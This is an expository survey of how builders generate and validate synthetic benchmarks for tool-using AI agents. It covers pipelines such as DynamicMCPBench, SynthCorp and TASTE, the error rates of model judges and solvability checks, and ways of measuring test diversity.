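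In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) object to pipelines that choose tools first and then write a question to fit them. They argue that nobody can recover the intended list of tools from the request alone, so the list includes tools that a good solution doesn't need. They also point out that many of ToolBench's generated requests and call sequences were flawed.

Some builders don't use generated requests at all. For *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) had human experts write 1,000 tasks for 36 MCP servers, partly because they think automated generation can make tasks worse and less natural. The experts also ran a reference solution for each task. This approach avoids the choice of order but brings back the cost of human work.

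### Exploring the tools before writing the test

DynamicMCPBench starts with a rough goal and writes the final request only after an agent has achieved it. A model reads the descriptions of a server's tools and proposes realistic goals in the words different kinds of users might use. An agent pursues one of these goals on the live server. If it succeeds, another model turns the record of its calls into a test, including a request that doesn't name the tools.

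The test lists effects that a solution must produce, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the whole sequence. The test can require the agent to call a suitable tool, sometimes with particular arguments, or require a certain value to appear in a tool's result. It can also forbid harmful actions, such as deleting the wrong file, and it fixes the order of two steps only when one depends on the other. The pipeline then grades the original run by these rules and rejects the test if a required effect is missing. About a quarter of the drafts fail this check.

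Kamiński and colleagues produced 1,845 tasks on 121 servers this way and evaluated models on 750 of them. Human reviewers judged 99% of those 750 questions valid but only 79% of their reference answers fully correct. So even a successful run can end with a partly wrong answer, which supports grading the run's effects instead of its answer.

The check on the original run didn't remove every bad test. Re-scoring flagged 104 of the 750 tasks as inconsistent with their own recorded runs, although the pipeline was supposed to discard such tasks. Leaving them out raised every model's score by about six points without changing the ranking.

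Live services create another difficulty because their answers change. When Kamiński and colleagues re-ran a sample of the recorded calls, only 33% of those that completed returned an identical result. They therefore give the tested agents saved results instead of live ones, so that every model is tested under the same conditions. But the saved results only cover calls like the ones the first agent made. An agent that finds a completely new solution gets an error message and fails, even if the solution would have worked on the live server.

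### Inventing records and customers

A test about the weather needs little more than a request and a tool call. To test an agent on changing a flight, a pipeline also has to generate a passenger, a booking and some available flights. If the test is a conversation, it also needs instructions for the simulated customer.

If a model writes these parts separately, they may not match. For instance, if the customer asks for the cheapest flight, the model might add a cheaper flight to the database than the one in the gold sequence, which would make the sequence wrong. A safer method is to create the records first, run the gold sequence on them to get the target state, and then write the customer's instructions using the details in the calls.

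DynamicMCPBench lacked some of these parts. Some of its otherwise valid tasks failed because a file or database table they mentioned wasn't there at test time. An agent could also fail for asking a sensible question, because the tests didn't allow for it.

Sometimes a pipeline must also generate the tools. In *MCPAgentBench* (2025), a model wrote a simple Python stand-in for each of 141 real MCP tools, using only the tool's name, description and parameters. Experts then reviewed and modified every function because the generated code could contain defects.

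*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) keeps invented records consistent by simulating the events that would have created them. The system, built at Google, produces a fictional company's databases and documents, along with questions for an agent to answer. A user describes the business and the complications to include, and a model proposes events such as daily sales or a change of policy. After the user approves the events, software turns each one into basic operations, such as creating a table, adding rows or writing a memo. It runs the events in calendar order and records every operation in a log that the tested agents never see.

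One small example covers 14 days at a coffee shop. On day 3 the shop starts recording each customer's choice of milk, and on day 10 it introduces free drinks for staff. The sales table therefore has no milk choices for the first two days. An old copy of the table remains in the database, and memos explain the changes. To count paid oat-milk drinks, an agent has to choose the right table and leave out the staff drinks. The same events produced the tables and the memos, so they are generally consistent about what changed and when.

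A model writes each question and a database query that answers it. Several models then debate whether the query is right, using the log as evidence. In the largest simulated company, a chain of coffee shops, one question was about several figures as of August 21, including the number of Bronze loyalty members. The draft query counted 880. The debating models found in the log that an event on August 26 had overwritten members' levels, so they switched to the historical records, which gave 826. Claude Opus 5.5 made the draft's mistake in all 12 of its attempts, so checking the draft against this strong model's answers would have confirmed the wrong number.

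Zhang and colleagues generated seven companies and 256 tasks. Each company took between about 20 minutes and 12 hours to build, depending mostly on its size. A model judge found faults in 12.7% of the relationships that the simulated events should have created within and between tables, often because a program had generated related values independently.

Zhang and colleagues argue that such faults don't affect the reference answers, because each query runs on the database that the simulation produced. The faults don't affect that calculation, but some generated documents also contradicted the data. An agent that reasonably trusted one of those documents could reach a different answer and fail.

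Other failures came from how agents presented their answers. When Opus 5.5 worked directly with the company's files, 56% of its failed attempts had the right numbers in a different format from the reference answer, such as names instead of ID numbers. Counting those as correct raised its score from 89% to 94%.

SynthCorp covers only part of what a customer-service test needs. It has no simulated user, and the agents read the company's data without changing it. It can test whether an agent finds the right sales figure, but not whether the agent can process a refund.

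### What people had to repair

Other builders have a model write the first draft and people correct it. Zhong and colleagues took this approach after GPT-4o did poorly on the travel requests. Their benchmark uses 43 functions from Booking.com, covering hotels, flights, attractions, car rental and taxis. The functions' descriptions were incomplete and sometimes wrong, so people had to correct them before generating any requests.

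Annotators chose 100 drafts with relatively complete sequences of calls from the 1,000 that GPT-4o wrote. They added details missing from the requests, such as a hotel check-in date or a taxi's arrival time. They also inserted missing calls, removed unnecessary ones and arranged the rest into the shortest sequence that answered the request. They fixed arguments that were missing, invented, incorrect or of the wrong type.

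The annotators then removed ambiguity. If two functions could both find a city's coordinates, the annotators never gave the agent both in the same test. A search for New York could return separate location codes for downtown, airports and attractions, so they kept one and deleted the others. These changes leave one valid sequence, which makes grading much easier. They also make the test less realistic, because an agent working with the real service would have to choose between those locations.

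To expand the set, GPT-4o wrote nine variations of each corrected request with different places, dates and other details. Less experienced annotators filled in the new arguments and removed ambiguous results. This produced 1,000 tests, but they contain only 100 distinct sequences of functions.

Zhong and colleagues wanted the larger set to make scores more stable. It probably does, but by less than you would expect from its size. If an agent's results on two variations of the same request have a correlation of ρ, then 1,000 tests made from ten variations each of 100 requests give about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9ρ) independent tests, or about 180 if ρ is 0.5.

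Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncTool*, started with existing tests instead of new requests. They took 358 tasks from BFCL and another benchmark, NESTFUL, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the requests and their gold sequences. The model had to make each task solvable from its starting state and include at least two calls, with later calls depending on earlier ones. Most of the results met these requirements, but people still found three recurring errors:

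- The model misunderstood the starting state, for example by telling the agent to enter a folder it was already in.
- It skipped a call that a later step depended on.
- It misunderstood what a function could do and gave it arguments in a format that it didn't accept.

Annotators checked each call and its result, then compared the whole sequence with the request. They reordered calls that were out of sequence, replaced vague wording with exact times, places and other details, and cut material they couldn't match. They repeated the process until they found no more errors in the 358 tasks.

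That care was particularly important because Shi and colleagues reused the tasks in combinations. AsyncTool gives an agent two or three tasks at once and delays the tools' responses, to test whether it can work on one task while waiting for another. The 358 tasks became 712 combined tests, so each task appears in about five of them on average. An agent passes a combined test only if it completes every task in it, so one impossible task would make about five tests impossible.

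## Which checks catch a faulty test, and what does each miss?

Builders usually run the cheapest checks first, so that people and expensive models review only the test cases that pass them. *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests whether packaged instructions help agents, works this way. A program confirms that each task has the required files and that the reference solution passes every test, then looks for leaked answers. People read the task only after these checks.

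The table lists six common checks in rough order of cost. Its example is a customer who wants to book tomorrow's cheapest direct flight with a saved card.

| Check | A fault it can catch | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema: a program compares each call with the tool's definition | The call has no reservation number | The call has another customer's reservation number |
| Execution: a program runs the gold sequence | The recorded flight isn't in the database | The recorded flight exists but isn't the cheapest |
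| Agreement: a program compares the result with an answer from elsewhere | The sequence returns a different fare from the source dataset | The source dataset has the wrong fare |
| Model judge: a language model reads the test case | The request doesn't say which card to use | The recorded date is one day off |
| Solvability: an agent attempts the task | The customer's instructions leave out the travel date | The grader ignores which card the agent charged |
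| Human review: a person reads the test case | The gold sequence breaks the airline's policy | A server fails while agents are taking the test |

### Schema and execution checks

A schema check looks at the names, types and permitted values in each call. It takes very little computation and can catch slips that people overlook. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) examined ConFETTI, a dataset of conversations written by people, and found a recorded call that gives a timestamp with an hour of 24 to a function expecting a plain date. A schema check would reject that call. In another conversation, the user asks for the balance of a savings account, but the recorded call contains the checking account number. A schema check would pass this call because both account numbers are valid.

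Models rarely make the mistakes this check catches best. In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found no invalid function or argument names in the data ChatGPT wrote for ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, even though much of the data was faulty in other ways.

Execution checks go further by running the gold sequence. *FACET* (2026), a pipeline for command-line tasks, accepts a task only if it meets four conditions:

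1. The environment builds successfully.
2. The grader rejects the starting state.
3. The reference solution runs without failing.
4. The grader accepts the state that the solution produces.

The second condition catches tests that an agent could pass by doing nothing. *CLI-Universe* (2026), another generator of command-line tasks, has the same requirement. The condition would have caught the τ-bench airline tasks that Zhu and colleagues' empty-response agent passed, but it would also have removed legitimate tests in which the agent should refuse. To keep those tests, a builder needs the grader to check something else, such as whether the agent explained the refusal.

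A gold sequence can also run without errors but not match the user's request. In one example from Iskander and colleagues, the user asks for the weather at "a specific location" without naming it, and the recorded call looks up San Francisco. The call returns real coordinates, so an execution check would not catch the mistake.

The problem is worse when a pipeline builds its grader from the results of the gold sequence. *CrossEnv* (2026), which generates tasks that span several software environments, runs the planned actions and uses their results to write the grading rules. It then resets everything and replays the actions to see whether they pass. The replay catches results that change between runs, but it misses a wrong expected value copied from the first run, because repeating the same actions produces the same wrong value. The rules also draw on the task's objective, which may expose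 some of these mistakes.

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle emotional customers, gives an idea of how much replay can miss. Its pipeline replayed the reference solutions and used a model to settle unclear cases. People then reviewed all 580 tasks by the same criteria and found that 101, about one in six, needed correction.

### Agreement with a recorded answer

A pipeline can catch some of these mistakes if it has a separately obtained answer to check against. Elder and colleagues compared each REST endpoint's result with that of the original SQL query, so an endpoint that ran but returned the wrong school would fail. If the SQL query itself was wrong, an endpoint would pass only by reproducing its error.

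The two answers also need to be independent, or they may share a mistake, as the draft query and Claude Opus 5.5 did in SynthCorp.

The comparison between a model's call and the expected answer can also go wrong. Agarwal and colleagues scored the same GPT-5.3-chat calls with BFCL's checker and with their own revised version. On BFCL's single-turn tests, BFCL's checker accepted 84% of the calls and the revised one accepted 87%. On xLAM-60K, a set of 60,000 examples from Salesforce, the figures were 17% and 82%. BFCL's checker rejected calls that put list items in a different order from the expected answer or left out an argument with a default value. It also stopped with an error when an argument contained a nested object.

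A pipeline that drops every test on which two answers disagree could therefore lose most of its good tests because of formatting differences. Looser matching is also risky, because the revised checker treats some phrases as equal when a small language model rates their wording as similar enough, and similarly worded phrases can mean different things.

### An early study of model judges

A model judge can read a request and notice that the calls don't do what the user wanted, as in the last of APIGen's three checks. Iskander and colleagues carried out an early and unusually detailed test of how well this works. They assessed items from ToolBench and ToolAlpaca by six criteria. Three concern the request:

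- **Specificity:** The request includes every detail needed to fulfil it. A question about "a famous actor's career" fails because it doesn't name the actor.
- **Coherence:** The parts of the request belong together. One user wants to look up a used car by its identification number and also see what is trending on Google.
- **Solvability:** The available tools can do what the user asks. One user wants to create a temporary email address, but the tools can only list domains and fetch messages.

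The other three concern the recorded calls:

- **Parameter alignment:** The argument values come from the request. The San Francisco call fails this.
- **Sufficiency:** The calls cover everything the user asked for.
- **Minimality:** The sequence has no unnecessary calls.

Solvability here is judged by reading the tool descriptions, without attempting the task. A request can count as solvable even if it leaves out a value that a tool needs.

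Iskander and colleagues annotated 50 training items from each dataset by hand, then had a 2023 version of ChatGPT judge the same items. ChatGPT caught only 36% of the ToolBench requests with missing details when asked directly whether a request was specific enough. It caught 84% when asked to extract each value that the tools required and mark the missing ones.

Iskander and colleagues then ran the automated judge on all the training data. It found at least one error in 84.0% of ToolBench's 125,000 items and 44.8% of ToolAlpaca's 4,200. Wrong argument values were the most common fault in both, affecting 47.9% of items in ToolBench and 33.1% in ToolAlpaca. The researchers suggest that ToolBench had a higher error rate because its requests needed more calls and its real-world tools often had unclear documentation.

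Models from 2023 both generated and judged the data, so these figures are a poor guide to the error rate of a pipeline built today. They were also only estimates. The published rates for the hand-annotated ToolAlpaca sample imply that people found 29 of the 50 items faulty, or 58%, while the judge flagged 44.8% of the full dataset.

Both training and test data had faults. Five annotators reviewed 674 of the 1,100 requests in ToolBench's test set and judged 32.7% unsolvable and 27.6% too vague. They repaired some requests and discarded 37.7% of the 674 as too flawed to fix easily, which left 420.

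Filtering the training data clearly helped on ToolBench. A small model trained on 10,000 items that passed all six criteria succeeded on 52% of the cleaned test set, compared with 35% after training on 10,000 random items and 45% after training on 73,000 unfiltered ones. On ToolAlpaca, where the data was better and the test set had only 100 requests, the differences were too small to be conclusive.

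### How many faults survive a good filter

On the 50 annotated ToolBench items, the judge had an accuracy of 0.86. Its precision was 0.89, which means that 89% of the items it flagged were faulty, and its recall was 0.95, which means that it flagged 95% of the faulty items. Iskander and colleagues published these rates without the counts behind them, but the rates imply roughly the following:

| | Flagged by the judge | Passed by the judge | Total |
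|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Sound items | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 45 | 5 | 50 |

If a builder had used this judge as a filter, five items would have passed, two of them faulty. The published rates are rounded, so the number passed could be anywhere from three to six, but two would be faulty in each case. The filter would have cut the share of faulty items from 84% to about 40%, which is a large improvement but would still leave the benchmark useless for most purposes.

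The judge missed very few faults. The trouble is that the original set had so few sound items that two missed faults made up a large part of what was left. In general, the share of faulty items after filtering is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the share of items that were faulty at the start, r is the judge's recall, and f is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. In this sample p is 0.84, r is 40/42 and f is 5/8, which gives 40%. If the same judge worked equally well on a set in which only 10% of the items were faulty, about 1.4% of the survivors would be faulty. A builder may therefore gain more from a better generator than from a better judge. The sample is tiny, though, and the estimate of f depends on just eight sound items, so these numbers are useful mainly as an illustration.

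Newer judges show the same pattern. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares model judges with a manual review of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.66, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.96 and 0.73. These rates imply that the manual review found faults in 25 tasks. GPT-5 would have passed 15 tasks, 2 of them faulty, and Sonnet 4.5 would have passed 17, 1 of them faulty.

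So the newer judges would have left a much cleaner set than the 2023 judge did, although their recall was about the same. Much of the difference arises because half the tasks they started with were sound. One would also have rejected 12 of the 25 sound tasks, and the other 9. A pipeline that can easily generate more tests can replace them, but the tests that pass may be less varied if the judge tends to reject particular kinds of task.

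A model judge can also miss errors that invalidate a gold sequence. Agarwal and colleagues decided against using a model to judge whether tool calls were correct, partly because it often approved calls with subtly wrong argument values. It is also hard to measure what a judge misses. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) notes that, for automated auditors of published benchmarks, agreement with experts' corrections isn't the same as true precision, because the experts may have missed some defects.

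### Solvability checks

A solvability check has an agent attempt the task, usually several times. It can catch missing information that an execution check misses because the gold sequence already contains the right values. For example, if a customer never mentions the travel date, the recorded calls will still run, but an agent can't know which date to use.

The pipeline in *CrossEnv* keeps a task only if the replay passes and agents succeed at least twice. *SearchArt* (2026), which generates questions for search agents, counts how many of an agent's attempts match the reference answer. Even one match is evidence that an agent can find the answer from outside sources. If none match, the question might be too hard, or it might be ambiguous, lack evidence or have a wrong reference answer, so *SearchArt* applies stronger checks. To favor difficult questions, it also prioritizes those the agent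 got right in no more than half of its attempts.

A few successes are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose a pipeline allows four attempts and keeps a task if at least two succeed. If an agent has a probability p of succeeding each time, the chance of keeping the task is

1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³

A sound but difficult task that the agent solves 10% of the time has only a 5% chance of surviving. If a customer has two saved cards and doesn't say which to use, an agent that picks one at random has a 50% chance of matching the gold sequence, so this faulty task has a 69% chance of surviving. More attempts would keep more of the hard tasks, but also more of the ambiguous ones. Reading the failed attempts would help reveal the ambiguity, because in each one the agent would have charged the other card.

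A solvability check also relies on the grader to judge success, so it can't detect a grader that accepts wrong results.

A pipeline can keep more of the difficult tasks by helping the agent. In *CLI-Universe*, the agent that produces the solution gets a hint from the task's internal plan, and the pipeline compares attempts with and without it. Success with a hint shows that the goal is reachable, but the request alone might still lack necessary information. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, a person completed selected tasks that every model had failed in all its trials. This is stronger evidence, but only for those tasks.

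Human reviewers can also measure how often a solvability check makes mistakes. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with unreliable colleagues, tests whether each task is solvable when all the evidence is available. The pipeline accepted 85 of 100 sampled candidates. Reviewers agreed with every acceptance but thought 7 of the 15 rejected tasks were fine.

Finding no faulty tasks among 85 is good evidence that the check rarely lets one through, although the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The rejections are worrying despite the overall agreement of 93%, because seven of them, nearly half, were wrong. If those seven tasks were harder than average, rejecting them made the benchmark easier.

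### Human review and the ConFETTI corrections

People can judge whether a request is realistic and whether the gold sequence does what the user meant, but they don't always agree. Iskander and colleagues first annotated the same 20 ToolBench items and measured their agreement using kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.67 for specificity, 0.51 for coherence and 0.41 for solvability.

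Human-written data also contains mistakes. ConFETTI has 109 human-written conversations, which Agarwal and colleagues split into 506 test entries. They were training a system to send each tool call to the cheapest model likely to get it right, and wrong labels would have harmed that training. GPT-5 received each conversation, the available functions and the recorded call, then flagged entries that looked wrong and proposed corrections. A person accepted or rejected each correction, or edited the entry by hand. A second round rechecked the edited entries.

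This process changed 71 of the 506 labels (14%). The most common fault was a wrong argument value, with 21 corrections. Another 14 recorded calls used the wrong function. In one case, the user asked for an appointment at 4:20 p.m. Eastern time (20:20 UTC), but the label had 09:20 UTC.

Agarwal and colleagues also clarified the user's request in 86 entries, nearly always because a date had no year. One user asked to fly "on the 25th of December", while the label required 25 December 2023. An agent that chose another year, or sensibly asked which one, would have failed. They added the year to the request and left the label unchanged. In total, they changed 138 entries (27% of the dataset), including 19 that needed both kinds of change.

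The human reviewer saw only the entries that GPT-5 had flagged, so they could correct false alarms but not errors that GPT-5 had missed. The 71 corrections therefore probably undercount the wrong labels. Checking a random sample of the unflagged entries would have shown roughly how many wrong labels remained.

Builders can also save reviewers' time by giving difficult cases more attention. For *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark in which tools sometimes malfunction, one person reviewed every generated test. Tests with problems such as ambiguous instructions or a possible leaked answer went to a second reviewer, and the builders removed any the reviewers couldn't agree on. Two people independently reviewed 200 of the final 1,106 tests so the builders could measure agreement before the reviewers discussed them.

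Even a careful reading of the task descriptions can't reveal faults that arise only when the software runs. In *Async-RBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that run in parallel, human judgements matched the graders' decisions on 96.6% of the items in a sample. Every disagreement came from a failure in outside infrastructure, and the builders reran the affected attempts.

### Checks in three recent benchmarks

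Recent benchmarks combine several of these checks, but they provide very different amounts of evidence that the checks work. *STAGE-Claw* has a separate agent inspect each generated task without solving or changing it. This checker looks at four properties:

- **Structure:** The task has a setup guide, a request, a hidden answer and a grading program.
- **Reproducibility:** Building the environment twice from scratch gives the same files, calendar entries, emails and other records.
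- **Verifiability:** The grading program can run and score the result objectively.
- **Difficulty:** The task includes complications such as conflicting sources or hidden dependencies.

The checker combines its findings into a weighted score out of 100, and a task needs more than 80 to pass. If a task fails, the authoring agent gets a diagnosis and tries to repair it. Tasks needed 2.67 repairs on average. Three annotators then reviewed 46 candidates that had passed the automated checks and excluded 6 (about 13%) as unacceptable.

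That figure is useful because it measures what the checker missed, but it doesn't show how many faults the annotators missed or whether the checker rejected good tasks. In a combined score, good marks elsewhere could also make up for a doubtful grader. Because the checker never attempts the task, its approval doesn't show that an agent could complete it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, built 30 of their 77 tasks by starting from a working scientific or engineering program. The pipeline runs the program in different scenarios and shows the agent six of the results. The agent has to write a program that behaves the same way in three hidden scenarios. Every task in the benchmark must pass three checks:

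1. The reference solution runs reproducibly and earns full marks on all the hidden cases.
2. The starting materials are incomplete enough that the agent can't succeed with a trivial change or by copying.
3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, acting as a model judge, confirms that the instructions contain enough information to satisfy the grader without revealing the answers.

Li and colleagues don't say how many tasks each check rejected, so the best evidence comes from the later test runs. GPT-6 Astra earned at least 95% of the marks on 24 of the 30 new tasks, which strongly suggests that those tasks can be solved from the information given. In the full benchmark of 77 tasks, no model reached 95% on 24 tasks, most of which are older. The reference solutions show that these tasks can be solved, but only the model judge has checked whether the instructions give an agent enough information to find a solution.

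Repeated evaluations of the benchmark's first version also exposed defects in its environments and graders that checks on individual tasks can miss. Among other repairs, Li and colleagues fixed three configuration errors that had prevented some tasks from producing any score.

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) relied more on human review. It uses 204 episodes in 26 groups to test whether personal agents improve by remembering earlier sessions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, working through coding agents, generated the requests, graders and expected results in the same process. If a model misunderstood a task, it could make the same mistake in all three, and they would still agree with each other.

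Three of the researchers ran and checked the tasks, and at least one reviewed each group. They confirmed that each task tested the intended ability and that its request was complete and logical. Any ambiguity had to be deliberate, and the user's preferences had to stay consistent between episodes. They also looked for distracting material that gave away the answer and for graders that didn't match the request. These checks cover faults that execution would miss, but Xue and colleagues don't report how many faults the reviewers found or how often two reviewers agreed about a task.

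To test the model judge that grades open-ended answers, two people scored 48 answers from 0 to 1 without seeing the judge's scores. Their scores were within 0.25 of each other for 97.9% of the answers, while the judge was within 0.25 of their average for 68.8%. This comparison helps assess the judge, but it doesn't show how many of the tasks are faulty. To estimate that, a second reviewer could check a random sample of the tasks without knowing the first reviewer's decisions.

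## How can a pipeline produce varied tests?

Language models tend to produce sets of tests full of near-duplicates unless the pipeline is designed to prevent it. Checks that remove faulty tests can't make the remaining ones different from each other.

### Why generated tests repeat themselves

A language model favours likely answers, so repeating a request tends to produce the same few. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a model for argument values at an ordinary randomness setting. It gave `john_doe` as the TikTok username in 16 of 20 cases, and US dollars as the currency just as often. ToolACE, a published collection of synthetic tool-use examples, was more varied, but half of a sample of 20 currencies from it were still US dollars. Tests that use only such common values can't show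 whether an agent handles less common ones, such as Norwegian kroner.

Asking a model to vary existing examples doesn't always make them more varied. When Greenstein and colleagues had a model replace the names, places and other details in APIGen's examples, the argument values became less varied, presumably because the replacements were even more conventional than the originals.

The choice of tools is repetitive too. When Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 sequences of airline tools, only 56 were distinct. The 50 airline tasks in τ²-Bench, which people wrote, have just 30 distinct gold sequences. Keren and colleagues blame the usual order of work, in which an author writes a scenario and then derives the tool calls from it, without checking which combinations of tools are missing.

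### Four ways to measure variety

Suppose a benchmark has four airline tests. In three, the agent looks up a booking, searches for flights and changes the booking. In the fourth, it looks up a booking and cancels it.

| Measure | What it captures | Result for the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | The share of short runs of calls that are distinct | 0.43 |
| Edit distance | The average number of changes that turn one sequence into another | 1.0 |
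| Entropy | How evenly the calls are spread over the tools | 1.87 bits, out of a possible 2 |
| Vendi score | The number of completely different tests that would be equally varied | 1.67, out of a possible 4 |

Each flight change has two pairs of consecutive calls and the cancellation has one, which makes seven pairs. Three of them are distinct, so the type-token ratio is 3/7, or about 0.43.

Turning a flight change into the cancellation takes two edits, one to replace the search with a cancellation and one to delete the last call. Of the six pairings of tests, the three that include the cancellation have a distance of 2 and the other three have a distance of 0, so the average is 1.

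Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each tool's share of the calls. The four tools here receive 4, 3, 3 and 1 of the 11 calls. The result is close to the maximum even though three of the four tests are identical, because this measure doesn't account for how the calls are combined.

The Vendi score starts from the similarity of every pair of tests. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, a framework for assessing synthetic tests, define the similarity of two tool sequences as 1 minus their edit distance divided by the length of the longer one. Two flight changes have a similarity of 1, while a flight change and the cancellation have a similarity of 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. These values fill a table with a row and a column for each test. Dividing the table by the number of tests and taking its eigenvalues, λ, gives

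Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Here the positive eigenvalues are about 0.79 and 0.21, which gives a score of 1.67. The score for four tests can range from 1, if they are identical, to 4, if they have nothing in common.

These scores are comparable only between sets of similar size, with tests of similar length. The word-level type-token ratio of Greenstein and colleagues' requests is 0.47 in a sample of 90 but 0.21 in the full set of 1,793, because common words recur as a set grows. Edit distances tend to rise with sequence length. None of the four measures shows whether a test is correct or whether anyone would make such a request.

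### How TASTE chooses its tool sequences

TASTE, Keren and colleagues' generator, therefore starts from the tool sequences. Its sampler is an n-gram model, a simple statistical model that picks each tool by looking at the two before it. The model keeps two tables of counts, one from plausible sequences and one from implausible ones. For a candidate tool t after a pair of tools c, it computes

S⁺(t | c) = [C⁺(c, t) + λ] / [C⁺(c) + λN]

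where C⁺(c, t) is the number of times t followed c in plausible sequences, C⁺(c) is the number of times any tool did, and N is the number of tools. The constant λ, set to 0.1, gives combinations that haven't appeared yet a small chance. S⁻ is the same quantity for implausible sequences. The probability of choosing t is then proportional to

[S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)]ᵀ

The exponent T starts at 3 and falls towards 1 during training. A higher value exaggerates the differences between tools, so the sampler sticks to well-supported patterns at first and spreads out later. (The full formula also has a weight on the implausible counts, which Keren and colleagues set to 1.)

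Suppose each table has ten examples of what came after looking up and cancelling a booking. In the plausible sequences, the next step was a flight search four times and never a flight change. In the implausible ones, it was a search once and a change eight times. With 0.1 added to each count, the ratio of plausible to implausible is 4.1/1.1, or about 3.7, for the search and 0.1/8.1, or about 0.012, for the change. With T at 1, the sampler would choose the search about 300 times as often as the change.

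The counts come from Gemini-3-Flash. It first evaluates the existing benchmark's gold sequences, which give the sampler its starting point. The sampler then tries 3,000 times to generate a new sequence, and Gemini labels each new one plausible or implausible and identifies the faulty calls. Only the runs that end in a faulty call count against a pattern.

By the end of training, Gemini accepted 86.7% of the airline sequences, compared with 16.7% when the sampler was based only on the existing sequences and 6.7% when it picked tools at random. Because Gemini also supplied the training labels, the improvement shows that the sampler learned to produce sequences that Gemini labels plausible. Gemini is instructed to judge whether a realistic scenario could lead to each sequence and to lean towards accepting uncommon ones. The pipeline never uses records of what customers actually ask for.

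The trained sampler produces a pool of 2,000 distinct sequences of up to 15 calls. TASTE then selects as many sequences as the original benchmark has tasks (50 for the airline domain and 114 each for retail and telecom). It uses K-medoids clustering, which divides the pool into K groups of similar sequences and keeps the most central member of each. The selection stays varied because each sequence comes from a different group, and choosing central members avoids highly unusual combinations.

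A weighted edit distance measures how similar two sequences of tool calls are. Inserting or deleting a call adds 1 to the distance. Replacing a tool adds 0.33 if the new one does a similar job, such as searching for one-stop flights instead of direct ones. If the jobs differ, the replacement adds 0.66 when both tools only read data or both change it, and 1 otherwise. When every edit had the same weight, the groups mixed sequences that served different purposes.

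### Writing the tasks and making them harder

For each selected sequence, Gemini-3-Flash generates a customer with step-by-step instructions, then writes the database records that the calls need. A program checks that the records exist and the gold sequence runs, and a model reviews the task against the company's policy.

Next, a verifier agent attempts the task in conversation with the simulated customer. It receives the gold calls as hints, in shuffled order and with some arguments masked. The hints help difficult but sound tasks pass this check, and the masking stops the agent from copying the solution without talking to the customer.

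Keren and colleagues tested the verifier on 136 tasks from τ²-Bench. They counted 17 of these as invalid because a later, corrected edition had changed them substantially. Of the tasks the verifier passed, all the airline ones and 97% of the retail ones were valid. It also rejected 25% of valid airline tasks and 17% of valid retail tasks.

These rates imply that the verifier passed about 2 of the 17 invalid tasks. As with a model judge, the share of passed tasks that are invalid also depends on how many drafts are faulty. If half were invalid and the verifier performed equally well, about 13% of the tasks it passed would be invalid. Like the hints in CLI-Universe, these can also supply information that the request lacks.

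Gemini-3-Pro then makes each task harder without changing its gold sequence. It picks from a list of tactics, such as steering the agent towards the wrong record, demanding something the policy forbids or holding back information. It also adds decoy records to the database. In one airline task, the original customer gives both reservation numbers and asks for the $50 compensation due. In the harder version, the customer withholds the numbers, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file and demands $150. If the rewritten task repeatedly fails verification, the pipeline tries a milder version and, if necessary, keeps the original.

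The result is τᶜ-Bench, which has 278 tasks and cost $725 to generate.

### Why scores fell on the new tasks

The table compares τᶜ-Bench with the corrected edition of τ²-Bench. The figures for successful runs use the shortest run that solved each task, or the gold sequence if no agent solved it.

| Old tasks → new tasks | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct gold sequences | 30 → 50 | 75 → 114 | 94 → 114 |
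| Average calls in the gold sequence | 2.8 → 11.4 | 4.8 → 10.7 | 4.5 → 6.5 |
| Type-token ratio (runs of 2 to 6 calls) | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.71 |
| Edit distance between gold sequences | 3.76 → 8.42 (+124%) | 4.89 → 7.07 (+45%) | 4.32 → 5.50 (+27%) |
| Edit distance between successful runs | 5.20 → 8.34 (+60%) | 4.18 → 6.70 (+60%) | 6.63 → 7.05 (+6%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash's score, with GPT-5.2 as the customer | 0.82 → 0.56 | 0.87 → 0.55 | 0.94 → 0.61 |

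The new tasks use a wider range of tool combinations, but much of the 124% increase in edit distance comes from longer sequences. The airline's gold sequences became four times as long, while the distance between them only slightly more than doubled. The comparison with GPT-6 Luna better isolates the sampler's effect, because the sequences in both sets had the same lengths. TASTE's 100 sequences included 68 distinct ones, compared with Luna's 56, and their type-token ratio was 0.84, compared with 0.49. But their average edit distance was only 5% higher, and Luna spread its calls more evenly over the tools. Keren and colleagues didn't check how many sequences in either set were plausible.

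Gemini-3-Flash's success rates on single attempts fell from 0.82–0.94 on the old tasks to 0.44–0.61 on the new ones. Its estimated rate of completing an airline task three times out of three fell from 0.68 to 0.28. The reported drop from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61 mixes the two measures, because the 0.28 is the three-attempt score and the other figures are for single attempts.

This is still a large drop, but other models fared differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost between 11% and 19% of its score, depending on the domain. DeepSeek-3.1 scored 0.47 on both sets of retail tasks when Gemini-3-Flash played the customer.

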